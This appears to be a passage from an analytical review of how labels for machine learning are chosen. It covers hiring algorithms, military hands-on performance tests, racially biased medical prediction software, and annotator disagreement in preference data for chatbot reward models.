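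The firm also assigned applications to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. Applicants who got past a strict recruiter did no better in interviews than those who got past a lenient one, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden quality. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired.

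The exploring algorithm would have interviewed almost six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants as the supervised one, but its hire rate would have been five percentage points lower. Some of the difference in who was interviewed comes from the bonus for rarity, since these groups were small in the training data. That bonus shrinks as results come in, so the effect would last only if the people chosen did well in interviews. Li and colleagues saw no clear decline in the effect over the 16 months they tested.

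They also tried simpler policies. Requiring the supervised algorithm to match the make-up of the applicant pool cut its hire rate to about 10 percent, apparently because it had to pick a fixed number from each group in every batch, however strong or weak that batch was. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm reduced the Black and Hispanic share from 24 to 14 percent and lowered the hire rate slightly.

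Li and colleagues reconstructed all of this from old records. When the exploring algorithm selected someone the recruiters had rejected, it had no interview result to learn from, so it learned more slowly than it would have in real use. In simulations where the applicants from one group became steadily better over a year, the exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised one, which rarely selected members of groups it had rated poorly.

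### Passing the interview and doing the job

With a hire rate of 10 percent, the firm holds ten interviews for each person it hires; at 32 percent, it would hold about three. This would free employees for other work even if the new hires were no better than the old ones.

A higher hire rate does not show that the algorithm selects better applicants, because the label records only whether the interviewers voted for someone and the person accepted. If the interviewers like squash players, an algorithm can raise the hire rate by sending them more squash players. Li and colleagues accept this and present their results as an improvement by the firm's own standards.

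The researchers had performance ratings for only 296 people in the training data, too few to train a model on, so they checked whether each model's scores were correlated with high ratings and promotions among people the firm had hired. Scores from the model of recruiters' decisions were negatively related to both, in some cases statistically significantly. The supervised algorithm's scores were positively related to both, but not significantly. The exploring algorithm's scores were also positively related to both, sometimes significantly. Versions trained on whether applicants received an offer, regardless of whether they accepted it, predicted top ratings but not promotions.

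The model that imitated recruiters did worst on every measure, although Li and colleagues warn that the few people with ratings may be unusual. Some of the final interviewers may also have later supervised and rated the people they had voted for, in which case the interview label and the rating would both reflect the same person's tastes.

### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

Whether a model trained on recruiters' biased decisions repeats their bias depends on how inconsistent the recruiters were, according to *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020).

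In a simplified version of Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One candidate is from a favoured group, whose members pass the interview with probability p₀, and the other is from an overlooked group, whose members pass with a higher probability, p₁. The recruiter is biased and usually picks the favoured candidate, but sometimes picks the other because of mood, weather or a sports result. Let q be the share of these choices in which the recruiter picks the overlooked candidate.

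A developer then trains an algorithm on the records, using the label "received an offer". Candidates the recruiter never interviewed count as failures. With enough data, the algorithm learns an average of q·p₁ for the overlooked group and (1 − q)·p₀ for the favoured group, and from then on it always picks whichever is higher. It therefore corrects the bias only if

q·p₁ > (1 − q)·p₀, or equivalently q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁)

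If 60 percent of overlooked candidates and 30 percent of favoured candidates would pass, the threshold is one third.

| How often recruiters pick the overlooked candidate | Learned average, overlooked | Learned average, favoured | Pass rate, recruiters' picks | Pass rate, algorithm's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | .30 | 30% | 30% |
| 25% of the time | .15 | .225 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | .24 | .18 | 42% | 60% |
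| 50% of the time | .30 | .15 | 45% | 60% |

If recruiters are perfectly consistent, the algorithm copies their bias exactly. At 25 percent inconsistency, it does worse than they do, because their lapses let in some good candidates whereas the algorithm applies the bias every time. Above one third, the accidental interviews reveal enough for the algorithm to reverse the bias. This threshold is lower when the true difference between the groups is larger. With pass rates of 90 and 10 percent, it would be one in ten.

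Inconsistency made Goldberg's clinicians less accurate, and a model helped by removing it. Inconsistency makes recruiters less accurate too, but it also leads them to interview some people they would otherwise have passed over, which gives the firm results for those people. Cowgill points out that the firm stops getting these results once a consistent algorithm makes its decisions. The exploring algorithm gets them through deliberate experiments instead.

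The threshold exists because the label counts uninterviewed candidates as failures. If the developer dropped them from the data, as Li and colleagues did, the algorithm would learn the true pass rates of .60 and .30 once recruiters had picked enough overlooked candidates to measure, even if they picked such candidates only 5 percent of the time. This assumes, as Cowgill does, that recruiters' lapses are unrelated to how good the candidate is.

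Inconsistency among recruiters can't correct for a biased interview. Suppose the interviewers wrongly fail half of the overlooked candidates who deserve to pass. The recorded pass rate for that group falls to 30 percent, the same as for the favoured group. The data would then not show that the overlooked candidates are better, even if recruiters chose candidates by tossing a coin. Cowgill proves more generally that beyond a certain level of bias in how outcomes are graded, no amount of noise in selection helps.

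Cowgill also shows that the usual measure of an algorithm's quality, how well it fits historical decisions, is highest when recruiters were consistent, which is when they have least to learn from it. A developer who avoids noisy data because models fit it badly will avoid the cases in which an algorithm could do most to reduce bias.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill then tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The algorithm's developers trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. Each application had more than a million variables, mostly counts of words in the résumé. The developers labeled each application by whether the company had made an offer, the shortcut that Li and colleagues avoided.

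Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, went straight to an interview. The company's human screeners reviewed the rest as usual. Interviewers did not know about the experiment.

Human screeners chose to interview about 50 percent of the candidates they were sent from this group. In the half of the group given automatic interviews, the share interviewed was 30 percentage points higher, and the rest had withdrawn. The two halves were otherwise alike, so any extra offers in the automatic half must have come from people the screeners would have rejected. About 37 percent of the extra interviews led to an offer.

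Cowgill reports that candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer, although the figure in the results section is about 15 percent. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted per day.

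Of the three results, only the amount of code measures work done. Colleagues reviewed each contribution, and the company didn't reward people for the number of lines, so employees had little reason to inflate it. But a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines, and the comparison covers only people who were hired. Passing the interview is the same sort of verdict the algorithm was trained to predict, so that result mainly shows that the algorithm had learned its label. Accepting an offer matters to the company, but it is the candidate's decision and doesn't measure ability.

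Cowgill's algorithm was trained on human decisions from a later stage of hiring, and Li and colleagues' algorithm on human decisions plus whether the candidate accepted the offer, but neither was trained on job performance. Together, the studies provide good evidence that a label from a later stage of hiring is better than a recruiter's first impression, and Cowgill's coding data suggest that some of the benefit carries over to the job. The studies can't show how much better a model trained on performance would have been, or whether it would have chosen the same people.

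The explanation for Cowgill's results is less well supported than the results themselves. Cowgill reports that the gains came from candidates whom screeners had treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the 2020 version of the paper is an unfinished draft. Some comparison figures are blank, and the section on the role of noise has a heading but no text.

### Penalties inside a model

In the best-known failure of a résumé screener, reported by Reuters in 2018, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. According to Li and colleagues, the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. They also mention an audit of another screening model, which gave the most weight to being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

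Such cases show that a model can infer an applicant's gender from ordinary words without being told it, but not whether applicants would have fared better with the recruiters. Cowgill proves that the weight an algorithm gives to a characteristic does not reveal who benefits when a firm uses the algorithm. An algorithm that takes one point off for inexperience will help inexperienced applicants if the recruiters were taking off three. To find out who benefits, a firm has to compare the algorithm's choices with those people would otherwise have made.

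### When managers overrule the score

Many firms give managers a score and let them decide whom to hire. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who could overrule a job test's recommendations. The test was a multiple-choice questionnaire, and an algorithm weighted the answers. Hiring outcomes were worse when managers overruled the test, according to a summary by Li and colleagues.

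An exception can still be right in a case like Meehl's broken leg, but on average the managers evidently made worse choices by overruling the test than they would have by following it. A firm that later trains a model on its final hiring decisions will include these exceptions in the labels.

Cowgill's experiment gives similar results for the screeners. Their ratings of the algorithm's candidates partly predicted who would pass the interview, but added nothing once the algorithm's score was taken into account. The screeners also tended to defer to the algorithm. When they judged candidates without knowing its choice, they approved 60 percent of those who had not withdrawn. When they knew it had recommended the candidate, they approved 85 percent. Decisions made after seeing a score are therefore poor labels for checking or retraining the system that produced it, because they partly repeat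 its output.

### Interview scores and later employment

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared professional recruiters with a widely used commercial algorithm that scores what candidates say in interviews. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and invited most applicants to record answers to five questions. The algorithm and at least one of four recruiters then scored each of 1,019 interviews from 0 to 5.

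About a year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn and found roughly 80 percent of them. The table shows how much more likely each result was for candidates who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Result a year later | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |
| In work, among those previously unemployed | 7.9 points | 1.2 points |
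| Senior job title | 6.1 points | −1.2 points |

About 44 percent of candidates found a new job or role. When both scores were used to predict this, the AI score kept almost all of its effect and the recruiter's score lost most of its effect. But the correlations behind the first row are only about .14 for the AI and .08 for the recruiters. The difference between the two scores was significant at the 5 percent level for seniority but not for either of the first two results. Avery and colleagues had not planned the seniority comparison in advance, and a senior title may reflect a career that was well under way before the interview.

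These criteria come later than the interview, but they still don't measure job performance. Someone finds a new job when another employer decides to hire them, so the system may simply be predicting employers' tastes. Klimoski and Strickland suspected something similar of assessors who predict promotions, namely that they share the tastes of the managers who decide them.

The AI system was also trained on human judgments, from more than 125,000 interviews that were each rated by two or three experts. It is therefore a model of the judge, but those experts were not the four recruiters it was compared with. Its ratings correlated less with the recruiters' ratings (.43) than the recruiters' ratings did with each other (.66). Its advantage may have come partly from averaging over many raters, as with the models of clinicians. It also scored only a transcript, so it could not have responded directly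 to a face or an accent, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

Avery and colleagues found signs that the recruiters formed one impression and stuck to it. A recruiter's score for the first answer correlated above .80 with the same recruiter's scores for each later answer. The AI's correlations were between .49 and .56. Adding the scores for later questions improved the AI's prediction of who would find a new job but barely changed the recruiters' prediction. The recruiters' scores also drifted upward during the day and became less predictive. The study had only four recruiters, so these patterns may not be typical.

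The recruiters' scores and the AI's would have produced different shortlists. Men made up 59 percent of the candidates, 63 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 percent of the AI's. The AI also ranked Black and Hispanic candidates higher than the recruiters did. The employment data don't show which shortlist was fairer, because discrimination by other employers would affect who found work.

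Many applicants dropped out when asked to record an interview. Only 40 percent of those invited did so, whereas 85 percent of a comparison group confirmed that they were still interested when no interview was required. Those who dropped out included well-qualified applicants, and women dropped out slightly more often than men. A model trained on recorded interviews will have no interview data from these applicants.

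### Trained raters as a source of labels

Systems that score interviews and written answers usually learn from ratings that people were asked to give, not from old hiring decisions. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies of machine learning in selection published since 2016. In the earliest study, a program scored candidates' written accounts of their past accomplishments. It agreed with highly trained raters about as well as they agreed with each other, at about .60, and saved an estimated $200,000 a year in raters' time.

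Agreement at that level means the program can replace one rater. If two raters correlate at .60, each correlates at √.60 = .77 with the average rating of a very large panel. A program that correlates at .60 with a single rater also correlates at .60/√.60 = .77 with that average, though this doesn't show that the panel is right.

Some studies also checked job performance. Campion describes work by Koenig and colleagues (2023), whose machine scores for assessment exercises predicted supervisors' ratings of managers and technical staff and, among warehouse workers, turnover and performance. Liff and colleagues (2024) found that their scores for automated video interviews predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance employees.

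Campion compares the size of these predictions to that of mental ability tests, about .20 before correction and .40 after. The gap between the two figures is somewhat suspect. Correcting .20 for a criterion reliability of .60 gives only .26. Reaching .40 also requires assuming that applicants' scores are about 1.6 times as spread out as employees' scores, and Sackett and colleagues disputed assumptions of this kind. In addition, most of the criteria were supervisors' opinions.

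Ratings from trained people still have several advantages over past hiring decisions as labels. A hiring decision reflects the candidate's quality but also how many posts were open, who else applied and whether the candidate accepted. A rater who scores an answer for problem-solving on a fixed scale judges only that answer. Raters can score everyone in the training set, including people the firm rejected, and several raters can score the same answer so that their quirks average out. A scale from 0 to 5 also carries more information than a yes or no.

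Separate ratings also let a firm choose how to combine them. The doctors in Einhorn's study coded biopsies well but combined their observations badly. A firm can ask people to rate communication and problem-solving, then use whatever performance data it has to decide how much each rating should count. It can't do this with a past hiring decision, which already combines everything using weights that nobody recorded.

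The case for ratings is indirect, because the studies in Campion's review did not compare the two kinds of label, and they involved different jobs and different information from the résumé studies. Training raters also does not remove the prejudices they share. Campion writes that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity, but also that a model will reflect any bias in the data it learns from. Campion recommends presuming that past data are unbiased until shown otherwise, and considers distinguishing real differences in skill from bias the most urgent research problem.

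## Measuring performance itself: what it takes and what it misses

A trained rater's score and an interviewer's vote are still opinions. To avoid relying on opinions, an employer has to watch people work and record what they get right. The fullest attempt to do this is the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project, which the US Department of Defense began in 1980.

The project grew out of a scoring error. In 1980 the department told Congress that since 1976 it had been giving low scorers on its entrance exam, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, higher marks than they deserved. About 250,000 people had enlisted who would not normally have qualified. Congress asked how this had affected the recruits' work, and the department could not answer. The services had always checked the exam against training grades, which came mostly from written tests. According to the National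 Research Council, these grades were no longer a credible defence of the exam after the error.

The U.S. military services spent more than a decade and many millions of dollars on a better measure of job performance. They tested more than 15,000 troops in about 30 jobs. In 1983, at the Defense Department's request, the National Research Council set up a committee to oversee the science.

### How the services built the tests

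Researchers began by listing every task in a job. After they removed duplicate and outdated tasks, 300 to 400 usually remained, but they had time to test only about 15. The basic Marine infantry test, for example, had to cover 13 areas of work in about four hours.

This meant leaving out tasks that were slow, dangerous or expensive. According to the National Research Council, testing one area, tactical measures, in full would have taken 368 minutes, two-thirds of it spent digging a fighting hole. Only the Marine Corps kept any live firing. A mistake by a jet engine mechanic could ruin costly equipment, so for some tasks the Air Force asked mechanics to point to the parts and explain what they would do.

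The researchers then divided each task into steps that an observer could mark "go" or "no go". The steps for inspecting a grenade launcher, for example, include setting the weapon to safe, removing the magazine and checking for ammunition. The score for a task was usually the percentage of steps done correctly. Examiners had to learn not to help, because those who had been supervisors tended to correct mistakes and demonstrate the right method.

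The tests measured how well people can do a job, not how well they usually do it. The National Research Council explains that the project left out motivation on purpose because the entrance exam was not designed to predict it.

### Examiners agree, but tasks differ

In a Navy study, two examiners watched 26 machinist's mates carry out 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. The examiners' total scores correlated between .97 and .99. For two supervisors' ratings, the best-known estimate of the correlation is .52, and newer estimates are .65. The National Research Council attributes the examiners' close agreement to the scoring method, which left little room for disagreement about whether someone had completed a step.

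But a mate who did well on one task often did badly on another. The researchers split the variance in task scores into parts. Lasting differences between the mates contributed 6.26 units, differences in which tasks each mate was good at contributed 25.84, and remaining error contributed 1.46. The reliability of a score from one task and one examiner is therefore

6.26 / (6.26 + 25.84 + 1.46) = .19

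Averaging over 11 tasks and two examiners reduces the last two parts:

6.26 / (6.26 + 25.84/11 + 1.46/22) = .72

With 18 tasks, reliability would be about .80. A study of 150 Marine infantrymen found the same pattern. The National Research Council also lists the correlations between Marine riflemen's first and repeat scores on each of 12 basic tasks, which ranged from .20 for a light machine gun to .73 for land navigation.

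If every worker takes the same 15 tasks, a model trained on such scores learns what predicts success on those 15, which may differ from what predicts success in the whole job. Adding more workers won't fix this. Giving each worker a different random set of tasks would turn this error into random error, which a model can average out, but the researchers would then have to adjust for some sets being harder than others.

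### Expert judgment in the choice of tasks

The measure still depended on opinion after observed steps replaced supervisors' opinions, because experts decided which tasks mattered and how much each should count. In the rifleman's total score, the basic tasks counted for 60 percent, firing a rifle for 25 percent and a few advanced tasks for 15 percent.

These weights affect how good the entrance exam appears. Scores on the part of the exam used to assign infantrymen correlated .51 with land navigation and .13 with rifle fire. Suppose a performance test consisted of only these two tasks, with equally spread and uncorrelated scores. The exam's validity would be .52 if navigation counted three times as much as shooting, .45 if they counted equally, and .28 if shooting counted three times as much as navigation. SIOP lists wrong weights as a separate fault in a criterion, called criterion distortion.

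Several services found that their experts disagreed considerably about how important each task was. The committee would have preferred to divide each job into areas and draw tasks from them at random, so that researchers could generalise to the whole job with a known margin of error. The services mostly let experts choose the tasks, partly because the services feared that a random draw would omit something essential and partly because policymakers were more likely to accept a test that looked like the job.

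Combining the scores also required a judgment. A tank crewman who is good with the radio and at navigation but poor with the cannon can have a respectable average, yet fail under a rule that requires a pass in every task.

### Ratings and written tests as substitutes

Hands-on tests are too expensive for most employers, so the project also checked whether cheaper measures would give similar results. The table shows how closely three of them agreed with hands-on scores in nine Army jobs: ratings of performance in the specific job, written job knowledge tests, and school knowledge tests, which covered only what the training course had taught.

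| Job | Ratings | Job knowledge test | School knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Cannon crewman | .25 | .41 | .36 |
| Tank crewman | .27 | .47 | .23 |
| Radio teletype operator | .28 | .56 | .39 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | .18 | .35 | .37 |
| Motor transport operator | .24 | .43 | .28 |
| Administrative specialist | .22 | .57 | .58 |
| Medical specialist | .22 | .46 | .44 |
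| Military police | .28 | .37 | .14 |

In every job, ratings agreed with hands-on scores less closely than job knowledge tests did. Random error does not explain the whole gap. If the ratings have a reliability of .65 and the other two measures .85, correcting for unreliability gives correlations with hands-on scores of .24 to .38 for ratings and .41 to .67 for job knowledge tests.

The committee concluded that ratings did not appear to be the best available substitute for hands-on tests. It added that the ratings may capture effort, leadership, discipline and military bearing, which the services value but the hands-on tests left out.

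Written tests have a different weakness. They share a format with the entrance exam, so people who are good at multiple-choice questions do well on both, and the exam appears more valid than it is. The average scores of Black and nonminority troops differed by .85 standard deviations on the general ability part of the exam and .78 on the job knowledge tests, but only .36 on the hands-on tests. The committee called these data thin. But if the hands-on tests are the better measure, the exam exaggerates the difference in job performance between the two groups.

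### Criterion deficiency

A criterion is deficient when it omits or underrepresents an important part of the goal. The hands-on tests were deficient as measures of a soldier's overall value because they did not measure effort. According to the National Research Council, deficiency is most serious when the missing part is related to the predictors.

Suppose that performance consists equally of skill and effort, that a résumé partly predicts both, and that the best possible prediction of performance from the résumé has a validity of .50. The employer measures skill perfectly and effort not at all. A model trained on this measure learns to predict skill alone. If the predictable parts of skill and effort vary equally and correlate at ρ, the matching index is

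G = √((1 + ρ)/2)

| Correlation between predicted skill and predicted effort | G | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .87 | .43 |
| 0 | .71 | .35 |
| −.5 | .50 | .25 |

With enough data, a model trained on supervisors' ratings that covered both parts of the job fairly would reach a validity of .50, even if the ratings contained a lot of random error. So noisy ratings of the whole job can be better labels than an exact measure of half of it. But if nothing on the résumé predicts effort, leaving effort out of the label doesn't lower the model's validity.

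### Circumstances, time and teams

Records of everyday output depend on the condition of the equipment, what coworkers do and, as the National Research Council notes of military recruiters, the state of the economy. A staged test avoids these influences, which are a form of contamination.

Outcomes also take time to measure. The exam error began in 1976, but the project meant to show its consequences was not due to finish until 1992. Jobs can change during such a delay. Unlike older tanks, which had to stop before firing, newer ones could fire on the move, so their crews had to respond quickly to targeting information from a computer. Performance records from the older tanks would be a poor guide to choosing crews for the newer ones.

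People's relative performance also changes over time. The project studied only troops in their first term of enlistment, partly because entrance exam scores predict performance less well as time passes. For example, suppose performance in each year correlates .8 with performance the year before and has no other link to earlier years. First-year and fourth-year performance then correlate at .8³ = .51. If a test correlates .40 with first-year performance, and is linked to later years only through the first, it correlates .20 with fourth-year performance. A firm that uses first-year output as its label may choose people who learn quickly over people who will be better in the long run.

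Finally, a result may belong to a team. Gottfredson includes the choice between individual and team tasks among the decisions that shape a performance measure. If a crew's score is the sum of four equally variable and uncorrelated contributions, it correlates only .50 with any one member's contribution. As with sales districts, this does lasting harm only if the assignment depends on the predictors. When the army puts promising recruits together, for example, some of their crewmates' work is wrongly attributed to their own backgrounds. Measuring each person's output separately avoids this but can penalise someone who stops to help a colleague.

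### Health costs as a label for health needs

Two medical studies show that a label based on recorded facts can be worse than one based on what people say. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2021), who worked on both, presented them together in a talk.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and more appointments.

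Cost understated Black patients' medical needs, though it comes from insurance records rather than a doctor's opinion and seems a reasonable measure, since sick people generally need more treatment. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. In the hospital's data, the average White patient had 1.20 active chronic conditions and cost $7,540 a year, or about $6,300 per condition. The average Black patient had 1.90 and cost $8,442, or about $4,400 per condition.

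The software therefore gave the same score to people with different needs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The count of conditions may understate the gap, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so it helps that the researchers also had laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

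Testing the software against its own label would not have exposed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Mullainathan explains that an accurate prediction of how much care people use is a biased prediction of their health when one group uses less care at every level of health.

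Two later papers returned to the same case. The 2025 study labelled a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the data, by total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and reports that its method could identify the least biased of these labels even from this small sample. The method can only compare labels that someone has already collected. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of predictors affects which patients get help when the label is biased. A predictor can do harm by helping a model learn the label's error, as in the earlier example of a university that supervisors like.

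### Patients' pain as a label for knee damage

The second case concerns arthritis of the knee. Doctors grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4, using a system developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and this had led researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

In 2021 Emma Pierson, Mullainathan and colleagues tested another explanation, that the grades miss damage that causes pain. They trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients, using each patient's reported pain as the main label. As a side task, the network learned to reproduce radiologists' grades and other readings. The researchers tested it on 1,295 other patients.

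| | Radiologists' grade | Network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap in pain explained | 9% | 43% |

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was still 9.7 points among people with the same grade, but fell to 6.1 among people with the same network score. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the grades did not record, and a network trained only to copy the grades would not have been rewarded for detecting them.

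Reported pain is subjective, and stress or isolation can make it worse. A knee X-ray doesn't show either, so for the network their effects are mostly random error and matter less. But insurance claims reveal a lot about a patient's access to care, so the cost software could learn the error in its label.

The network could still have been predicting pain by inferring a patient's race or income from the X-ray. Pierson and colleagues checked this and found that it also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial and income groups. Networks trained on a mix of patients explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, but a network trained without any Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much.

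The network left most of the variation in pain unexplained, the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using, and all the patients in the study came from one research programme. Using the network's score in place of the grade would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11 to 22 percent, but nobody tested whether those patients would have benefited. Later researchers also used patients' reports as labels. One such model, described in the review *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* (2025), predicts whether pain will get worse over the next four years.

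### When an outcome deserves more trust than a rating

Gottfredson proposes judging a performance measure on its validity, reliability, cost, acceptability to the people concerned and resistance to deterioration in use. Validity comes first because the others don't matter if the measure doesn't capture performance that serves the organisation's goal. In medicine, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers ask whether the quantity they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can answer this by listing what the measure leaves out and considering whether the predictors contain information about it.

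The variables that predict an outcome can reveal a fault in how it was labeled. The checklist cites a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. Similarly, if a hiring model relies heavily on sales district or date of hire, its label may be faulty.

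A more direct test is to measure something closer to the goal for a small random sample, then check whether people with the same predicted score do equally well on that measure across groups. Cost failed this test, although it had looked like a good label by some measures of predictive accuracy.

The outcome should also be consistent when the same people do different tasks or work at another time or place. An employer may learn less about a worker from the outcome of a single task than from a supervisor's rating based on a year of work. The outcome also has to keep measuring the same thing when it is used repeatedly. Gottfredson points out that hands-on testing at one site can take weeks, so people who have taken the test have plenty of time to tell others what is in it.

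Even a measure that passes these tests may not be worth its price. The National Research Council suggests that a cheaper substitute might be adequate if it leads to the same choice of predictors and the same rules for selecting people. A firm can check whether ratings meet this standard by measuring performance both ways for a few hundred workers, fitting a model to each measure and comparing the resulting lists of hires. If the lists are nearly the same, the firm can use ratings. Otherwise, it needs to find out which measure is further from the goal before relying on either.

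## Human preference labels for language models

Chatbot developers rarely find out whether an answer helped the person who asked, so they pay people to compare answers. These annotators judge answers much as supervisors judge employees. They disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices, and they may share tastes that have little to do with how good an answer is.

### From choices to scores

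The Bradley–Terry formula, which links a reward model's scores, r, to annotators' choices between answers A and B, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. If a share p of annotators chooses A and the model has enough data, it learns the difference

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

When 75 percent of annotators choose A, for example, A scores 1.10 points higher than B. Disagreement is informative here because the scores are closer when annotators split more evenly.

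The table shows how two kinds of error change the learned difference. In the third column, annotators click the wrong answer in one comparison out of ten. In the fourth, they share a liking for an irrelevant feature of B, which leads ten in every hundred of them to switch from A to B.

| Annotators who really prefer A | Learned difference, no error | With random slips | With a shared tilt toward B |
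|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.39 |

Random errors shrink every difference, but A still scores higher. The labelers' shared bias puts B ahead in the closest pair. Collecting more labels makes each figure more precise but doesn't remove that bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to annotators' working conditions. If a condition such as stress affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the probability of choosing A in those labels by δ, the overall probability of choosing A rises by f × δ, regardless of the number of annotators. For example, if stress affects 20 percent of labels and shifts the probability by 15 percentage points, an evenly split pair becomes 53 to 47, and the model learns a difference of 0.12 points between responses that should score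 the same.

Annotators who work for the same vendor may also judge alike, so a large workforce can provide less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group correlate at .1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. This clustering makes the tilt harder to measure but doesn't enlarge it.

The formal argument holds for any shared tilt, but the particular tilt that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose is still a hypothesis. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for instance from reading about violence or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Their values for f, δ and the correlation are only illustrations, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. A direct test would need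 each annotator's assignment history, which is rarely public.

### How far annotators agree

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports one of the larger recent measurements of agreement between human judges. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Kappa was .43, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was .50 for law and regulation and .35 for the arts.

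Other studies report higher and lower rates of agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent agreement between annotators on 300 pairs of answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that 50 online participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset only 56.1 percent of the time.

Many disagreements are over close calls. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators judged 120 pairs and could declare a tie. The researchers excluded one annotator who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. This raises the agreement figure but doesn't show that the excluded annotator was wrong. Among the other five, 63 percent of disagreements were between someone who declared a tie and someone who picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, their average kappa was .68.

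How readily an annotator declares a tie seems to be a personal habit, like a supervisor's strictness. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators judge answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Only ten people did both, and their rates of answering "neutral" on the two tasks correlated .73.

The study of research reports treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper limit on how well any model could predict its labels. The real limit may be higher, because two experts both make random errors, while a model that has learned the typical preference makes none. If disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, each expert would choose the typical preference 82.7 percent of the time, which gives 71.4 percent agreement between two experts (.827² + .173² = .714). A perfect model could then match an expert 82.7 percent of the time. If the experts instead agreed completely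 on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit would be 71.4 percent.

### The same person, asked again

Few datasets include repeat judgments of the same comparison by the same person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of them. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent.

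Some tasks produce more consistent judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, their new rating never differed from the first by more than one point, yet their overall ratings correlated only .47 with those of other annotators. Supervisors also agree with themselves more than with each other.

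*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently people scored similar items in two existing datasets. Participants scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on 100-point scales. The researchers paired very similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20 percent of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36 percent in PluriHarms.

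In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, an annotator gave different scores to identical content. One annotator scored the same polite reply to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion to report, and another 14 to opinions that people formed on the spot from whatever seemed important. The researchers selected these cases for their large gaps between scores, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such inconsistency is.

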